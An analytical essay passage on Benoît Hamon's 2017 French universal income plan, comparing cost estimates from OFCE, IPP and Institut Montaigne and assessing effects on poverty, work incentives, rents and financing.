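Hamon came fifth in the first round of the presidential election on 23 April 2017, with 6.4% of the vote. In mid-March he had been fourth in the polls and was already losing Socialist supporters to Macron. Many other left-wing voters chose Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who won 19.6%. It is hard to know how much the universal income contributed to Hamon's loss of support. Jean-Luc Gleyze, the Socialist president of the Gironde département, later said that people had been shocked that Liliane Bettencourt, the L'Oréal heiress, could receive it. The March plan would have excluded her, but some of the people it was meant to reassure had apparently not heard about the change.

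Hamon was still defending the idea in May 2019, when he presented it in an interview with Martin (2019) mainly as a way to give workers bargaining power. His example was a nursing-home care assistant who earns 1,300 euros a month and receives another 800 as universal income. The assistant could go part-time without losing money, and the resulting staff shortage would push employers to improve pay and conditions.

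The example depends on a payment that does not shrink as earnings rise. With that payment, the assistant would have 1,450 euros on half pay. Under the March formula, the assistant would have had about 1,020 euros, well below the original wage. Hamon was therefore arguing for something much closer to the plan he had set aside during the campaign.

In his 2020 book, *Ce qu'il faut de courage*, Hamon wrote that the campaign had failed to persuade those who called the universal income an unfundable utopia, and had disappointed those who expected a great social reform. "We lost on every ground," he wrote. According to Sabaté, Hamon thought that many early enthusiasts felt cheated when a realistic proposal replaced the utopian one from the primary.

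In the book, Hamon also argues on moral grounds that everyone has a right to an individual share of society's wealth, because earlier generations built it up. Sabaté finds this argument incomplete because Hamon does not explain why the shared inheritance should be paid to individuals in equal amounts rather than spent on public services or distributed according to need.

His former party has since stayed closer to the March version. In February 2021 the Socialists presented a bill for a minimum income, which Sabaté describes as automatic and individual but still means-tested.

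## What the revised plan would have cost, and who would have gained

The campaign's figure of 35 billion euros a year for the first stage was probably too low. Three outside estimates of the March version put the net cost at about 39, 42 and 49 billion euros. They differ mainly in their treatment of couples and of students who were still on their parents' tax return.

### The OFCE estimate

*Universal basic income* (Madec and Timbeau, 29 March 2017) put the gross cost of the March formula at 51 billion euros a year, the highest of the three figures. The estimate came from Ines, a microsimulation model that applies a proposed rule to a large sample of real households and adds up the results. It covered the 20 million households whose main adult was aged 18 to 64, since pensioners would receive nothing. Of these households, 11.6 million would gain an average of 4,400 euros a year.

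Madec and Timbeau then deducted the roughly 15 billion that ending the RSA and the prime d'activité would save. The campaign had not settled how the payment would interact with other benefits, so they assumed that housing aid, family benefits and scholarships would count as income and reduce the payment. On that basis they deducted another 6 billion, which brought the net cost to 30 billion.

This estimate was close to the campaign's figure, but it left out most young adults. Of the 5.2 million people aged 18 to 24, about 3.5 million were on their parents' tax return and would have had to leave it to receive the payment. Madec and Timbeau put the gross cost of including them at 25 billion euros. That is almost exactly 3.5 million times 7,200 euros, so they seem to have assumed that none of these young adults had any earnings, which makes the figure too high. They then subtracted up to 5.2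 billion for the tax relief that parents would lose, and a little for scholarships and housing aid. The deduction for tax relief is too large, because they assumed that every family was getting the maximum of 1,500 euros per child. Their total came to about 49 billion.

Nearly all these families would have had good reason to switch. A student with no income would have gained 7,200 euros a year, while the parents lost at most 1,500. Even a young adult earning 1,700 euros a month gross would have received about 1,600 euros a year. The 49 billion is therefore a better guide to the cost than the 30 billion.

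### The IPP estimate

A week later, on 6 April, a team at IPP presented its own figures, from a model called TAXIPP. Ben Jelloul, Bozio and colleagues (2017), in *Vers un revenu de base*, put the gross cost at 33 billion euros before adding young adults, and the net cost at 19 billion. They divided the 19 billion into three parts:

- Paying everyone entitled to the existing benefits, including those who did not claim, would cost 4.2 billion.
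- Raising the basic amount to 600 euros and counting other benefits at the 27.4% rate would cost 7.4 billion.
- Letting people with higher earnings qualify would cost another 7.4 billion.

Extending the payment to everyone aged 18 to 24 would add 23 to 25 billion euros, for a total of at least 42 billion. The team was less sure of the added cost because its survey data did not cover young people in student residences or young workers' hostels, and nobody knew how families would change their tax arrangements.

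IPP's total is lower than OFCE's largely because of how it treated couples. In its main version, IPP assessed couples jointly and paid them less than twice the single amount, as the RSA does. Setting the amount and the income limit for couples at twice the single level would have cost another 14.5 billion euros, with 10 billion going to couples who already qualified and 4.5 billion to those who newly would. Madec and Timbeau's estimate for OFCE already gave couples twice the single amount. On that basis, IPP's total would be at least 56.5 billion, well above OFCE's.

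The doubled version is also closer to what Hamon's side described, because spouses could choose to file separately. That choice could have raised the cost further. If one spouse earned 4,000 euros gross and the other nothing, the couple would receive 104 euros a month under the joint formula, but 600 euros, less the lost tax advantage, if they filed separately. Madec and Timbeau did not model couples choosing the option that left them better off, and acknowledged that this made their estimate too low.

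Antoine Bozio, who co-wrote the IPP study, had signed the January article in *Le Monde* that backed the idea, according to the list of signatories in La Vie des idées (2017). His support does not seem to have biased the study in the plan's favour, since the IPP's total was at least 7 billion euros higher than the campaign's.

### The Institut Montaigne estimate

Institut Montaigne estimated that the revised plan would cost 36 to 42 billion euros, and used 39 billion in its totals. It considered this consistent with the campaign's assumptions but did not show its calculation. Among young adults, it counted only those who were not on their parents' tax return. If that meant only those who had already left their parents' return, the estimate omits the same 3.5 million people as OFCE's figure of 30 billion.

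The table gives net costs in billions of euros a year.

| Estimate | Without the group in the next column | Young adults added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | no breakdown | no breakdown | 35 |
| Institut Montaigne | no breakdown | no breakdown | 36–42 |
| Ben Jelloul and colleagues, main version | 19 | 23–25 | 42–44 |
| Madec and Timbeau | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Ben Jelloul and colleagues, double amount for couples | 33.5 | 23–25 | 56.5–58.5 |

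The middle columns are not quite comparable because IPP added everyone aged 18 to 24 as a separate step, while OFCE's estimate of 30 billion already included the 1.7 million of them who filed their own tax returns.

The campaign could have reached a cost of €35 billion by leaving out most students, but it counted students among its 19 million recipients. With them included, the cost would more likely be between €42 billion and €58 billion. In its comparison of the main candidates, OFCE also warned that Hamon risked underestimating the cost.

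### Who would have gained

Madec and Timbeau estimated that the poorest tenth of households would have gained an average of 257 euros a month, raising their standard of living (income adjusted for household size) by 38%. The next tenth would have gained 137 euros, or 13%. The poverty rate, the share of households below 60% of the median standard of living, would have fallen from 13.4% to 8.5%. For those still in poverty, the typical gap below the poverty line would have narrowed from 17% to 11%.

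Inequality would also have fallen. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. In France it would have fallen by 0.04, to 0.26. That would have moved the country from the middle of the European ranking to nearly the most equal, as the lowest value in the European Union in 2015 was 0.25.

The gain for the poorest tenth is surprisingly large, given that a single person already on the RSA would have received only about 65 euros more. But a couple with no income would have gone from 805 to 1,200 euros, and a 22-year-old living alone without a job from nothing to 600. No tenth of households gained more than 120 euros a month on average in IPP's main version, which paid couples less and left young adults for a separate calculation.

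Young adults probably account for much of this difference. *Revenu de base* (Ben Jelloul, Bozio and colleagues, 2018), a later study for 13 *départements* considering a local trial, modelled a smaller payment that also started at 18. The poorest tenth gained a lot on average, because it included people under 25 who were no longer on their parents' tax return and could not claim any minimum benefit. Some of them may have been students whose parents helped them in ways that tax data miss, so they would have been less poor than their gain in income suggests.

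The same study found that under-25s who became eligible came from families at every income level, so every income decile gained on average. The same would have applied to Hamon's plan. OFCE's poverty and inequality results exclude the 3.5 million young people on their parents' tax returns, so they describe the 30-billion-euro version. Including these young people, for another 19 billion, would have helped many students with little money of their own, but part of the money would have gone to well-off families.

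The 2018 study also shows how much of the cost came from Hamon's more generous terms. It modelled aALTERNATIVE payment of 461 euros a month for a single person with no earnings, roughly what the RSA paid in 2016 to someone who also received housing aid. The payment fell by 30 cents for each euro earned and reached zero at net earnings of 1,536 euros a month. Paying it automatically to everyone entitled from the age of 18 would have cost 16.2 billion euros a year, less than half of IPP's total for Hamon's plan. It would have reached young adults and people who did not claim existing benefits, but would have done much less than Hamon's plan for low-paid workers.

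### Work, wages and rents

None of these estimates accounts for changes in people's behaviour. The 2018 study described such changes as crucial and presented a trial as the way to measure them. Testing the smaller payment on a sample of people would have cost 2.8 to 4.8 million euros a year, depending on the starting age.

The plan would have affected the incentive to work differently for different groups. Under the existing system, a single person who left the RSA for a full-time job on the SMIC and claimed the prime d'activité gained about 747 euros a month, leaving aside housing aid. The March formula would have left this gain almost unchanged, at 746 euros. For a 22-year-old with no income, the gain from taking such a job would have fallen from about 1,280 euros to 746, because someone without a job would have received 600 euros instead of nothing. That is still a substantial gain, though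 some students might have given up part-time jobs.

The effect on people receiving unemployment benefit is harder to assess. In a later version of their presentation, dated 23 May 2017, Ben Jelloul and colleagues examined a basic income of their own design that treated wages and unemployment benefit alike. Under that scheme, a single tenant who lost a job on the SMIC would have lost 123 euros a month, compared with 316 euros under the existing system. Hamon's formula also counted all taxable income at one rate, so it would probably have cushioned job losses in a similar way. This cushioning also weakens the incentive to find a new job quickly.

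The plan could have pushed wages up or down. AMD 35 raises the worry that society would pay part of people's wages in place of their employers. The minimum wage (SMIC) would have stopped employers from cutting the lowest wages, but employers paying slightly more could have offered smaller rises. But workers with some income besides their wages can hold out for better pay, as Hamon argued.

Fondation Concorde, using the example of a 750-euro payment to everyone, thought that landlords in places like Paris would raise rents until the gain disappeared. The March version would have given most working tenants far less, and many of their neighbours nothing, so landlords would have had less extra income to take through higher rents. Rents could plausibly have risen somewhat where housing was scarce, but were unlikely to cancel the whole gain.

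### Where the money would have come from

OFCE's results also leave out the financing, so they show many households gaining and none paying for the plan. The campaign specified only the 10 billion euros from halving the CICE and gave no amount for the robot tax. That left 25 billion euros to be found on the campaign's estimate of the cost, and 39 billion on OFCE's.

BIEN reported that Cagé expected growth to close much of the gap. The idea has some basis, since people on low incomes spend most of any extra money, which raises sales and tax receipts. But French taxes and social contributions came to about 45% of GDP, so recovering 25 billion euros a year would have taken about 55 billion of extra output. Each euro of the 35 billion would have had to raise GDP by nearly 1.6 euros every year. That was very optimistic, especially as employers would have lost 10 billion in tax credits at the same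 time.

The campaign's forecast that growth would reach 2.5% in 2019 was also optimistic. According to Institut Montaigne, France had not grown that fast since 2004. The government forecast 1.9% for 2019, and the official body that reviews such forecasts had already called that figure optimistic.

Hamon's other promises also needed funding. Institut Montaigne estimated that his whole programme would add 104 billion euros a year in spending by 2022, more than a third of it for the universal income. It also estimated 21.6 billion in new revenue, nearly half of it from the CICE, and 2.5 billion in savings, while other measures would have reduced revenue by 10.8 billion. That leaves a gap of about 91 billion a year, or about 80 billion if Hamon had met his full target for recovering money from tax evasion. These figures exclude the robot tax, which would have had to raise at least that much to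 close the gap.

Madec and Timbeau compared the cost with existing taxes. Income tax raised 74 billion euros a year, so it would have had to rise by more than half to bring in another 39 billion. According to Institut Montaigne, only 46% of the country's 37.4 million tax households paid it, so the increase would have averaged about 2,270 euros a year for each paying household. Property tax and the wealth tax together raised a little under 30 billion and would have had to more than double. Either choice would have reduced inequality further, because richer households would have paid most of the increase. It would also have left many households worse off, and Hamon never had to say which ones.

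### A like-for-like comparison with January

Hamon's later figure of 35 billion euros covered only the first stage of his plan. His earlier figure of 300 billion was for the final stage, paying 750 euros to every adult, which remained in his programme. The drop of nearly 90% between the two figures was therefore not a cut in the cost of the full plan.

Institut Montaigne estimated the cost of the January version's first stage at 38 to 45 billion euros, and Fondation Concorde put it at 45 billion. Institut Montaigne's estimate for the March version was 36 to 42 billion. The total had hardly changed, but the money would have gone to different people. The table compares Institut Montaigne's gross figures for January with those of IPP's main version for March, in billions of euros a year.

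| First stage | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 38.9 | 23–25 |
| Everyone older | 5.8 | 19 |
| Total | 44.7 | 42–44 |

The two institutes used different methods, so small differences between their estimates mean little, but the shift between age groups is too large to dismiss as a difference in method. Means-testing the youth payment saved about 15 billion euros, and extending the payment to low-paid workers over 25 used up nearly all of that saving. If couples had received twice the single amount, the March version would have cost more than the one it replaced.
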